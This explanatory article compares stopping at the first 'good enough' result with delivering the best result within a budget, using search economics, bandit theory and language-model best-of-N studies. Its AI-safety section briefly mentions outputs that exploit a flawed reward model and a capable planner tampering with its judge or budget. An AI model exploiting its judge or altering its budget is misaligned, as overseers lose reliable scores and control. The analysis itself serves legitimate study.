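# Stopping at "good enough" or delivering the best within a budget: two ways to end open-ended work

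## What are the two ways to end a task that has no natural end?

Many tasks have no natural end. A crossword is done when the grid is full, but an essay, a logo or a computer program can nearly always get better with more work, so someone has to decide when to stop. One common rule is to stop at the first result that is good enough. Another is to decide in advance how much work to do, then deliver the best result. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied both rules for decades, mostly under different names. Researchers on language models (programs that write text, such as those behind chatbots) have returned to these rules because a model can produce hundreds of drafts.

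### One essay, both rules

Suppose a newspaper asks a language model for an essay on whether the town should keep its library. An editor scores each draft out of 10. The first ten drafts would score 6.1, 7.4, 5.8, 8.2, 7.0, 6.6, 9.1, 7.7, 6.9 and 7.2.

If the newspaper takes the first draft that scores 8 or more, it gets the fourth, with 8.2, and the model never writes the other six. If it pays for ten drafts and prints the best, it gets the seventh, with 9.1. The threshold and the number of drafts matter as much as the choice of rule. Paying for four, five or six drafts would also have given the newspaper the fourth draft, and paying for three would have given it the second, with 7.4. With a threshold of 9.5, none of the ten drafts would have qualified.

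A *candidate* is one finished attempt at the task. The *generator* is the person or model that produces candidates, and the *judge* scores them. The judge can be a person, a suite of automatic tests, a language model with a marking scheme, or a *reward model*, which is a program meant to give higher numbers to better text. *True quality* is how good a candidate is by the standard the judge is meant to measure. The *bar* is the score at which a candidate counts as good enough. The *budget* is a limit on attempts, time, computation or money, set before the work starts.

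The *threshold rule* is then:

```
repeat:
    make a candidate and score it
    if score >= bar: deliver it and stop
```

And the *best-within-budget rule*:

```
while budget remains:
    make a candidate and score it
    if it beats the best so far: keep it as the best
deliver the best
```

The literature on language models has names for the simplest versions, in which every candidate is an independent draw from the generator. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the threshold rule *rejection sampling*. It returns a random pick from all the candidates the generator could produce that meet the threshold. *Best-of-N* draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

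Best-of-N fixes the number of attempts in advance but doesn't guarantee a final score. Rejection sampling guarantees a minimum score, but the number of attempts varies by chance and averages 1 divided by the *pass rate*, the share of all candidates that reach the bar. If one draft in five passes, the newspaper needs five drafts on average, but about one time in 87 it will need more than twenty. Dorner and colleagues suspect that this unpredictability is one reason why rejection sampling has had little attention as a way to improve a model's answers. Another is that best-of-N allows all the drafts to be made at once, while rejection sampling requires checking each draft before requesting another.

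### Where the rules come from

Herbert Simon introduced the threshold rule to economics in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed that people know all their options, rank them and take the top one, but Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. In his simplest alternative, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable, hears offers one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that price. Such a rule can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal sequences. By looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each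 of the two positions he tried.

Simon gave two reasons for rating both $16,000 and $25,000 as just "satisfactory", even though the seller would surely prefer $25,000. First, the seller may never be able to choose between the two offers, because he must answer one before he hears the next. Second, extra money may add so little beyond some point that a two-valued scale is a fair approximation. The first reason is weaker for essays, because a writer who rejects a draft still has it, while a seller may lose a buyer he turns away. Continuing therefore takes only the work of writing the next draft.

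The word *satisficing* came a year after the idea. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) recounts that Simon formed it in 1956 from "satisfy" and "suffice" and illustrated it with a mathematical model of foraging. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, found that satisficing typically does worse than optimisation when the chooser knows the options and their probabilities. It can do better than far more elaborate methods when the possible outcomes are unforeseeable or too numerous to search.

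Satisficing also works better when there are several criteria. The newspaper could require at least 7 on accuracy and at least 7 on style, and accept any draft that meets both minimums. To pick the *best* draft, it must first decide how many points of style make up for a lost point of accuracy. Simon considered this a main advantage of aspiration levels, and Reverdy and colleagues make a similar point about engineering, where any design that meets the specification may be acceptable.

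The best-within-budget rule is closely related to *anytime algorithms* in computer science. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) proposed them for problems such as a robot recognising objects on a conveyor belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has only until the object reaches the end of the belt, and that time varies. An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment, always returns an answer, and gives answers that improve with time in a well-behaved way. Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed much of the later theory, distinguished these interruptible algorithms from *contract algorithms*, which must be given their running time before they start.

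Best-within-budget is interruptible if the drafts are written one after another, because after the first draft there is always something to deliver and the best score so far never goes down. The bare threshold rule is closer to what Dean and Boddy call one-shot improvement, where stopping early yields nothing. However, their analysis assumes that the answer becomes more useful over time, and in the essay example only the editor's score is sure to rise.

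### What each rule leaves open

If the generator can't write anything that passes the threshold, the loop runs forever, because the pseudocode has no line for that case. Simon offered several ways to avoid this. The chooser can lower the aspiration level after repeated failures, or widen the search to options he had not considered. The house seller can also set a final day on which he will accept a fallback price low enough to be sure of a sale.

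With a fallback in place, the seller can calculate the right bar for every earlier day by working backwards. Each day's bar should equal what he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day. Say he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must accept the offer on the third day. The third day is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the bar for the second day. On the second day, he has a half chance of selling, for $17,500 on average, and a half chance of waiting for a day worth $15,000. The second day is therefore worth $16,250, which is the bar for the first day. The bar falls as the deadline approaches. Simon added that the calculation needs almost complete knowledge of future offers. A seller without it will start with a high bar and adjust it as offers come in.

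A writer can go back to the best rejected draft, an option the seller may not have. Products built on AI agents can add this fallback and a limit on attempts to the threshold rule. The combined rule accepts the first draft that meets the threshold, or the best draft if none does within the limit. When the threshold is too high for any draft to meet, this is the same as the best-within-budget rule.

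The best-within-budget rule requires choosing what the budget counts, such as drafts, hours or dollars. Drafts written in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, so a limit on hours barely restrains a buyer with enough computers. A limit on the number of drafts ignores how long each one is. A limit on money should include the cost of judging the drafts, and when a human editor reads every draft, the reading may well cost more than the writing. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the basic trade-off between reward and computation. Generating more drafts raises the expected score but takes more computation, and each further draft raises the score less than the one before.

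Neither rule specifies whether the attempts are independent. Best-of-N assumes that they are, but most people write one draft and then rework it. In a *revision loop*, the generator receives the judge's score or comments and reworks the same piece. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) analyses an arrangement in between, a form of rejection sampling in which each new attempt may depend on all the earlier ones. Once attempts depend on each other, the simple formula for the average number of attempts no longer holds, because the chance of passing changes from one attempt to the next. A revision can also make an essay worse, so a writer who wants to deliver the best version has to save the old ones.

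### Why the choice bears on AI safety

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, helped make how a task ends a safety question. Much of the earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI had imagined a single agent pursuing an open-ended goal. Drexler proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services instead. The online forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

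Drexler argued that if an objective covers only a limited place, period and scope, optimisation doesn't push towards effects outside those limits, because they add nothing to the objective's value. If the objective also penalises resource use and side effects, abilities that the task doesn't need only lower its value, and stronger optimisation removes them. He compared this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers optimised it for speed. He did not think this made AI safe by itself, because people can give AI services harmful tasks, and several harmless services might combine into something that behaves like a dangerous agent.

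The two stopping rules supply different parts of such a bound. A bar limits how good the result has to be, but not the time or resources spent if the drafts keep failing. A budget limits time and resources, but a higher score is always better until the budget runs out. Neither rule, as written above, penalizes side effects. Drexler's argument therefore doesn't clearly favor one rule over the other, even before considering what a capable planner might do to the judge or to the budget itself.

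### When the score is not the quality

So far the editor's score has stood in for the quality of the essay. A simple model separates the two:

$$\text{judged score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write this as $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the metric, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses the same model with different letters.

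Suppose the seventh draft, which scored 9.1, has a true quality of 6.9 and an error of +2.2 because the editor overrated its charming opening. The fourth draft, which scored 8.2, has a true quality of 7.9 and an error of +0.3. The threshold rule then delivers the better essay with less than half the work. If the two errors are swapped, the seventh draft has a true quality of 8.8 and the fourth only 6.0, so the extra drafts were well worth writing. Judging which rule is better therefore requires some idea of how errors behave in general, not just in one example.

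Both rules favour high scores, and a high score can come from high quality or from a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, and the error averages zero, the expected true quality of a draft with score $s$ is

$$\mu + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(s-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $a$ the variance of true quality and $b$ the variance of the error. Let drafts average 7 and let quality have four times the variance of the error. A draft that scores 9.5 is then, on average, worth 9. If the variances are equal, it is worth 8.25. Part of every high score is luck, but a higher score still means a better draft.

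That result depends on very large errors being very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi model optimisation as considering only cases that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. For independent drafts, this is the threshold rule with a rising threshold. In their normal case, with quality varying more than error, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. In another case, where huge errors are more common and tend to go with poor quality, expected quality falls towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the outcome depends strongly on how often such errors occur. *Overoptimisation* is the point past which a higher judged score goes with lower true quality.

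Three tests can be used to compare the rules. One is what they deliver on the same budget. When a candidate is either good or bad, as with a program that works or doesn't, the danger is a *false pass*, a bad candidate that the judge scores at or above the bar. The relevant measure is *precision*, the share of passing candidates that are good.

The two rules can also be compared by how vulnerable they are to the judge's errors and to people who know about those errors. This depends largely on *selection pressure*, which is how far a stopping rule shifts what it delivers away from the generator's ordinary output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit a flawed reward model. Raising the bar also increases selection pressure, so a fair comparison has to match the settings of the two rules.

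The two rules also differ in how hard they are to set. A budget is at least set in familiar units, while a bar is set in the judge's scores, which may mean different things from one task to the next. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) rejects a single fixed bar for language models because the scale of reward scores varies so much between prompts. Instead, it sets the target for each prompt at the score that only the top 1% of the model's answers to that prompt would beat.

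## Which rule finds better work when the score can be trusted?

If the judge's scores are accurate and every extra draft uses resources, stopping once a draft reaches a well-chosen score gives better results for the resources used than making any fixed number of drafts. A fixed number does better when stopping early saves nothing, or when producing drafts one at a time is slow. Economists worked out most of this between 1961 and 1985 by studying how shoppers compare prices and workers look for jobs.

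### When one more draft is worth its cost

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, facing a set of closed boxes. She pays to open a box, sees the prize inside and decides whether to open another. When she stops, she keeps only the best prize. The boxes can differ in cost and in their odds, but drafts from one language model are like identical boxes, because each costs the same amount, $c$, and has the same chance of any given score.

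Say the best score so far is $y$. Another draft helps only if it scores more than $y$, so its expected gain is the average excess over $y$, counting every lower-scoring draft as zero. This gain shrinks as $y$ rises. At some score $t$ it exactly equals the cost of a draft:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-t,\,0)] = c$$

Here $v$ is the score of the next draft. Weitzman called $t$ the *reservation price*. For identical boxes, the best rule is to continue until a draft scores more than $t$, so $t$ is the threshold for "good enough".

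The equation accounts for only the next draft, but that is enough to decide whether to stop. Once the best score is above $t$, the next draft isn't worth making, and neither is any later one, because the best score never goes down. If the best score is below $t$, the next draft is worth making even if it is the last.

In *Search*, a survey of the field, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain that the bar stays the same throughout because someone who rejects an offer and keeps looking is in the same position as someone just starting. An offer that was too low an hour ago is still too low, so the searcher never wants to go back to it. With no deadline, it therefore doesn't matter whether rejected offers remain available.

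The bar depends only on the scores above it. If the model's mediocre drafts became terrible, the bar wouldn't move, but if its best drafts became better, the bar would rise. Weitzman showed that when the boxes differ, this can make it right to open the worse-looking one first. In his example, a company can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one in five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and better on average, yet the company should start with omega, because if omega succeeds it won't need to develop alpha. Starting with omega is only slightly better, with an expected net value of 56.3 against 55.9. An editor might likewise do well to try an erratic writer before a steady one.

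### Twenty drafts on average, or exactly twenty

Suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so each extra point makes a score about 2.7 times rarer. Suppose also that each draft costs the newspaper the equivalent of 0.05 points. The expected gain above a bar $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and the best bar is where this gain equals the cost of a draft, at $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. One draft in twenty reaches that bar, so the newspaper needs twenty drafts on average, which cost the equivalent of 1.0 point. Drafts that pass exceed the bar by an average of 1 point, so the average final score is 4.0 and the net gain is 3.0 points.

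*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) gives the method for a newspaper that must fix the number of drafts in advance. Stigler's buyer decides how many sellers to ask for a price, then buys from the cheapest. If half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, a buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking a second saves 25 cents on average, a third saves another 12.5 cents and a fourth about 6 cents more. The buyer should add sellers until the expected saving from one more equals the cost of asking. In the essay example, the $N$th draft raises the expected best score by $1/N$. The twentieth draft adds 0.05, exactly its cost, so twenty is the best fixed number, tied with nineteen.

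| | Bar of 3.0 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drafts | 20 | 20 |
| Average score delivered | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Average cost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Net payoff | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The two newspapers spend the same on average, but the one with a bar spends more when it is unlucky and less when it is lucky. In 64% of cases, at least one of the twenty drafts reaches 3.0, and the first to do so is about the ninth on average. The newspaper with a fixed number then writes about eleven more drafts, which raise the best score by less than they cost. In the other 36% of cases, no draft reaches 3.0, and the best averages only 2.4. Continuing would be worth 3.0, but the newspaper with a fixed number stops. Each mistake lowers its result by about 0.2 points on average, and together they account for the difference of 0.4.

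Honka, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2019), in *Empirical Search and Consideration Sets*, give an extreme case of searching too long. A shopper commits to three shops, finds the best possible price in the first, and visits the other two anyway. Sequential search avoids this because the shopper decides after each price whether to go on. John McCall applied the idea to a worker who receives job offers one at a time in *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970).

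The newspaper could also use the advantage to reduce the number of drafts instead of raising the score. If it lowered its bar to 2.6, it would still average 3.6, the same as the best of twenty, but would need only 13.4 drafts on average, a third fewer. With exponential scores, the reduction stays close to a third for any large number of drafts.

### Deadlines and parallel work

Setting the bar at 3.0 assumes that the newspaper has no deadline. About one search in 22 needs more than sixty drafts, which is too many for a newspaper that goes to press tonight.

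Weitzman's rule still applies if there is time for at most twenty drafts, because it works for any number of identical boxes. The newspaper keeps the bar at 3.0 until the last draft, and if none passes, it prints the best. It doesn't need to lower the bar because it can return to any earlier draft. Simon's house seller couldn't return to an earlier offer, so he had to lower his bar as the deadline approached.

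With this limit, stopping at the bar takes 12.8 drafts on average and delivers a score of 3.4, for a net payoff of 2.8. Writing all twenty delivers 3.6 but nets only 2.6. Which is better depends on whether the newspaper can use the money or time it saves. If it has already paid for twenty drafts, or has hired the writer for the day, another draft costs nothing and it should use all twenty. As the cost per draft $c$ approaches zero, the bar rises towards the highest possible score, and the threshold rule turns into best-within-budget.

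The answer is different when the searcher earns a reward in every period until the deadline, like someone living on a salary while looking for a better job. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2025) studies this case. Each period, the searcher either keeps the current option or gives it up permanently for a new one, aiming to earn as much as possible in total before time runs out.

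Someone who is always satisfied keeps the first option they draw, and someone who is never satisfied keeps drawing at random until the end, so both can expect to earn only the average reward. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold for "good enough" is above the average reward but finite, and that it rises with the time available. With 100 periods and rewards on a bell curve, it is 1.6 standard deviations above the average, a level that about one option in eighteen reaches.

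They also find that setting the bar too high does more harm than setting it too low by the same amount. The same is true in the essay example, where a bar one point too low reduces the net payoff from 3.0 to 2.6, and a bar one point too high reduces it to 2.3. In their model, however, the searcher loses by continuing because good options go unused in the meantime. That fits a shop that tests advertisements while running them, but not a newspaper that prints one essay at the end, so the model doesn't show that a writer with a deadline should settle early.

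The delay from scoring each draft before ordering the next can also be a disadvantage. Weitzman noted that his model leaves out parallel search. Morgan and Manning (1985), in *Optimal Search*, covered it by letting the searcher choose how many rounds to search and how many samples to take in each. A single round gives Stigler's fixed sample, and one sample per round gives sequential search. Morgan (1983), in *Search and Optimal Sample Sizes*, had already studied how the best sample sizes depend on deadlines, fallback options and whether the searcher can return to earlier options.

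To see the effect in the essay example, add a charge of 0.2 points for each round of waiting, however many drafts the model writes in that round. The net payoffs are:

| Rule | No charge for waiting | 0.2 points per round |
|---|---|---|
| One draft at a time, with the best bar | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| One batch of 20, keeping the best | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Batches of 10, with the best bar | 2.9 | 2.5 |

With the charge, sequential search goes from the best of the three to the worst, because every draft now subtracts 0.25 points and the newspaper has to lower its bar to 1.4. Batches of ten with a bar of about 2.5 do slightly better than a single batch of twenty, because the newspaper can order another batch if the first is unlucky and wastes fewer drafts if it is lucky. When drafts subtract little and delay subtracts a lot, most of the benefit comes from working in parallel, and the bar adds only a little.

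### When nobody knows the distribution of scores

The equation for the bar requires knowing how often the generator produces each score. In 1961, Stigler saw the same difficulty for buyers in an unfamiliar market, who don't know how widely prices vary and so can't calculate how many sellers to ask. He suggested that they would learn how much prices vary by "some sort of sequential process" and left the problem to others.

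When early drafts show how good later ones are likely to be, every fixed bar can be wrong. Suppose an editor hires a writer without knowing whether the writer is weak, with every draft scoring 6, or strong, with half of drafts scoring 7 and half scoring 9. The editor loses half a point for each draft. If the first draft scores 6, the writer is weak and the editor should accept it, because another would be no better. If it scores 7, the writer is strong, and another draft has an even chance of gaining two points, so the editor should ask for one. The best rule therefore accepts a 6 and rejects a 7, but any bar low enough to accept a 6 would also accept a 7.

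Such cases occur only when a low score indicates that better ones are unlikely. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) showed that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, though the bar they set can change as the searcher learns. Landgren and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kohn and Shavell that uncertainty can raise the best bar, because the searcher also learns from each new offer what else may be available.

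Checking a fixed number of prices is simpler, and shoppers may prefer it. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, compared fixed-sample and sequential search with records of people's browsing and purchases, and found that fixed-sample search fit better. Shoppers went back to earlier sites in ways that sequential search with known prices doesn't predict, and the prices they saw didn't seem to affect whether they kept looking. The way people shop may not be the way that would save them the most money. It is also hard to tell from such records which model shoppers follow, and Honka and colleagues note that the answer can depend on what researchers assume shoppers already know about prices.

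### A bar learned from the drafts

Language models are a good setting for learning the bar because a program can score many drafts of the same answer and calculate as it goes. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Yusuf Kalayci, Vinod Raman and Shaddin Dughmi apply Weitzman's rule without knowing the distribution of scores in advance.

Their program has to put scores and costs in the same units. It estimates each prompt's top-1% score, which serves as the target, and converts every score $v$ into an *acceptance rate*:

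$$\min\left(\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\;1\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the target. The formula adapts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to convert the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The acceptance rate is 100% for an answer that reaches the target, 54% for one that falls a point short, and 24% for one that falls two points short.

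The program then works as follows:

1. It generates a minimum number of answers and scores them.
2. It fits an exponential curve to the top half of the scores, after a transformation, to estimate how often very good answers occur.
3. It calculates the bar from Weitzman's equation, using a deliberately optimistic estimate of how good further answers could be.
4. It stops if the best answer so far reaches the bar. Otherwise it generates another answer and updates its estimates.

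The optimism makes the program less likely to stop too soon after a few poor answers, and it fades as the sample grows. For a simpler version of the method and exponential scores, Kalayci and colleagues prove a limit on the expected loss compared with someone who knows the distribution from the start. If the program's confidence bounds hold, the loss is at most about the size of an average score, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is loose, since an average score in the essay example is 1 and the whole net payoff is only 3.

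The experiments used 100 prompts from each of two collections, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, the researchers generated 960 answers and replayed them in 100 random orders to compare the stopping rules on the same answers.

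In the first experiment, they deducted from the score for each answer and compared the results. The learned bar matched or beat the best fixed number of answers in nearly all cases, even though they chose that number with hindsight. In the second, they gave best-of-N the average number of answers the learned bar had used for each prompt. The learned bar had a modest advantage at larger budgets, winning just over 54% of comparisons with ties counted as half, but won only about 50% at the smallest.

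The third experiment measured how many answers each method needs to reach the same average acceptance rate. At rates of 75% or more, the learned bar needed 15–35% fewer answers than best-of-N. The reduction generally grew as the target rate rose, but it shrank close to 100%, where the program often reached the limit on the number of answers. This range is plausible given the essay example, where a perfectly set bar needed about a third fewer answers.

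The wins, acceptance rates and savings in these results all depend on the reward models' own scores, and no person read the answers to check whether they were equally good. The experiments show that a learned bar can reach a given score with less computation, but not that the answers are as good as the scores suggest.

### When scores are right only on average

Even a fair judge may give the same essay 7 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. If the errors average out to zero, the newspaper can ask for more readings and take the mean, but then it has to decide how many readings to get as well as when to stop writing. Averaging doesn't help with an editor who always overrates a charming opening.

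Suppose that independent readings of a draft vary around its true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. If eleven readings average 8.0, the newspaper can be 95% confident that the draft's true quality is above a bar of 7.5. Showing with the same confidence that the draft is better than a rival whose readings average 7.5 takes about 22 readings of each, or 44 in total. With noisy scores, showing that a draft is "good enough" therefore takes fewer readings than showing that it is "best", because the rival's true quality has to be estimated too, whereas the bar is known.

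Statisticians study such choices as *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. Each try of an option gives a noisy reward, and the chooser wants to learn which option has the highest average. The two ways of ending the search have close counterparts here. In *fixed-confidence* identification, the chooser continues until the probability of a wrong choice is below some level. In *fixed-budget* identification, the chooser has a set number of tries and minimizes the probability of a wrong choice.

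With fixed confidence, the number of tries depends on how precise the answer has to be. Reverdy and colleagues cite a lower bound for finding an option within $\epsilon$ of the best with a probability of error of at most $\delta$. The number of tries must grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ requires four times as many tries, while cutting the chance of error from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the number. Most of the tries go to separating nearly equal options, where a mistake matters least. A fixed budget limits the number of tries, but the chooser may end up less certain than they wanted.

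Newspapers also make some choices repeatedly, such as which instructions to give the model each week. For these choices, the total loss over time matters, and researchers call this total *regret*. If the newspaper measures its loss against the best instructions, the total never stops growing. Reverdy and colleagues describe a classic result that any good method must keep trying each inferior option occasionally, and that the number of these tries grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time.

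This changes when the bar is reachable, meaning that at least one option's average reward is above it. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, count a loss only when the chosen option's average reward is below the bar. Their method, SELECT, first runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and randomly picks one of the choices it made. It tries that option many more times, then keeps using it as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays above the bar. If the estimate falls below, SELECT starts again with a longer trial. Feng and colleagues prove that when the bar is reachable, SELECT's total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

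The limit depends on how far the best option exceeds the bar. With a finite number of options, it is roughly the number of options divided by that margin, so the loss can still be large when the bar is just below the best option. No method can avoid this entirely, because even with two options, the loss in some cases is at least proportional to 1 divided by the margin. If no option reaches the bar, SELECT has about the same guarantee against ordinary regret as the algorithm it started from.

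Feng and colleagues compared SELECT with Thompson sampling, a standard method that aims for the best option, using four options with average rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. With a bar of 0.93, SELECT's total loss levelled off and was lower than Thompson sampling's. With an unreachable bar of 1.5, the two methods had about the same ordinary regret.

Part of the advantage comes from how they measure loss. A newspaper with a bar of 7 that settles on instructions averaging 7.1 has no satisficing regret, even if other instructions would average 9. This measure suits a retailer that wants to keep products in stock 90–95% of the time and gains little from doing better. But if a newspaper's readers would notice the difference between a 7 and a 9, the measure would miss a loss that continues every week.

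## How often is the delivered work right when the judge makes mistakes?

So far the judge's scores have been right, at least on average. A judge can also be plainly wrong, and the simplest way to study this is to treat each piece of work as either good or bad. Suppose a draft for the newspaper is good if all its facts are correct, and bad otherwise. The editor passes or rejects each draft, but misses some errors and objects to some correct facts.

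### The precision of passing work

The *true pass rate*, $T$, is the share of good drafts that the editor passes. The *false pass rate*, $F$, is the share of bad drafts that the editor passes. Statisticians call them the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If a share $\pi$ of the model's drafts are good, then a share $\pi T$ of all drafts are good and pass, and a share $(1-\pi)F$ are bad and pass. The precision of the passing drafts is therefore

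$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose 30% of drafts are good, and the editor passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 300 are good, and 270 of these pass. The other 700 are bad, and 70 of these pass. So 270 of the 340 passing drafts, or 79%, are good.

The threshold rule delivers a random pick from the passing drafts, so it delivers good work 79% of the time. If the drafts are independent, one that passes after forty rejections is as likely to be good as one that passes on the first attempt.

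Precision depends on the judge only through the ratio of $F$ to $T$, and it falls as that ratio rises. An editor who passes 45% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones also delivers good work 79% of the time, but needs 5.9 drafts on average instead of 2.9 because they reject more drafts, including good ones.

With a limit of $N$ drafts, there is also a risk that nothing passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of delivering good work as

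$$\text{precision} \times \left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

where $s$ is the pass rate, here 34%. With five drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 87%, and 79% of 87% is 69%.

| Drafts allowed | Good draft delivered | Bad draft delivered | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 2 | 45% | 12% | 44% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% |

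Allowing more drafts helps only while the limit is low, when most failures are searches in which no draft passes. Once the limit is high, nearly all failures are wrong drafts that the judge passed, and more drafts don't prevent those.

Iyengar derived the formula for systems that make all $N$ candidates and choose at random among those that pass. It also holds for a newspaper that stops at the first pass, because choosing at random among the passing drafts is the same as shuffling all the drafts and taking the first that passes. If the judge only passes or rejects, stopping early doesn't make the delivered draft any less likely to be right. With a limit of five, the newspaper gets the same 69% from 2.6 drafts on average.

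### The same average number of drafts

Most judges give a grade instead of a verdict, so the newspaper has to choose a bar, and each bar has its own $T$ and $F$. Raising the bar lowers both. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots $T$ against $F$ for every bar. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the bar is so high that nothing passes, to the top right corner, where everything does. A judge who guesses produces a straight diagonal line, and the better the judge, the further the curve bends above that line.

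Dorner and colleagues proved that for any one task, the ROC curve and the share of good candidates determine how often each rule delivers good work. For the threshold rule, the average number of candidates $C$ and the accuracy $A$ are

$$C = \frac{1}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}, \qquad A = C\,\pi\,T$$

In the example, $C$ is 2.94, and $2.94 \times 0.3 \times 0.9$ gives 79% again. For best-of-N, the accuracy is

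$$A_N = 1-(1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

where $\psi(F)$ is the chance that a candidate scores below the bar whose false pass rate is $F$. The second term is the chance that the winner is bad. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the winner, it is bad with probability $1-\pi$, and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. The integral averages over the scores that a bad candidate can get.

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for the same average number of candidates, the threshold rule is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The curve is concave exactly when a candidate with a higher score is never less likely to be good than one with a lower score.

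To see why, compare the best of ten drafts with a bar that one draft in ten reaches. Both use ten drafts on average. The threshold rule always delivers a draft from the top tenth of what the model can write. Best-of-ten fails to do so whenever none of its ten drafts is in the top tenth, which happens in 35% of batches. In luckier batches it can choose among several excellent drafts, but this doesn't make up the difference:

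| Chance that the delivered draft is in the model's | Bar that one in ten reaches | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| top 5% | 50% | 40% |
| top 10% | 100% | 65% |

The threshold rule is more likely to deliver a draft from any top fraction of the judge's scores. If higher-scoring drafts are more often good, the rule is also more likely to deliver a good draft. As when the scores are accurate, the advantage comes from continuing after low scores and stopping after a high one.

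The difference can be large. When the editor only passes or rejects drafts, the threshold rule delivers good work 79% of the time, using 2.9 drafts on average. Choosing the best of three, with a random pick if none passes, delivers good work 58% of the time, and the newspaper would need about ten drafts to reach 78%. This comparison measures effort in drafts rather than hours and sets no limit on how many drafts the threshold rule can use.

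### Why early results don't predict later ones

Now suppose three editors pass exactly the same drafts but differ in how they use their top mark. Ann has no top mark. Ben gives his to a third of the good drafts he passes and to no bad ones. Cara never gives hers to a good draft, but gives it to one bad draft in a hundred, perhaps because she loves a certain kind of vivid invention. Best-of-N then delivers good work this often:

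| Drafts | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 70% | 74% | 69% |
| 20 | 79% | 96% | 70% |
| 100 | 79% | 100% | 40% |

With two drafts to choose from, the three editors' results are indistinguishable. With a hundred, Ben always picks a good draft, and Cara picks a bad one more than half the time. The difference takes even longer to appear under the threshold rule. When the newspaper accepts any draft with a pass mark, all three editors deliver good work 79% of the time. When it accepts only top marks, Ben always delivers good work and needs 11 drafts on average, while Cara always delivers bad work and needs 143.

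Small budgets mostly test whether a judge can recognise poor work, and large budgets test whether the judge can tell good from bad among the work that scores highest. A judge may be much better at one than the other. Best-of-two depends on the judge only through the area under the whole ROC curve, but as the number of candidates grows, only the bottom left corner matters. If $r$ is the slope of the curve there, both rules approach the same accuracy:

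$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 1-\pi}$$

The slope is how many times more likely a good draft is than a bad one to get a score at the very top. Ann's slope is 9, which gives a limit of 79%. A slope of 50 would give 96%. Both rules have the same limit because a very high bar and a very large batch both select drafts with the highest scores the judge ever gives.

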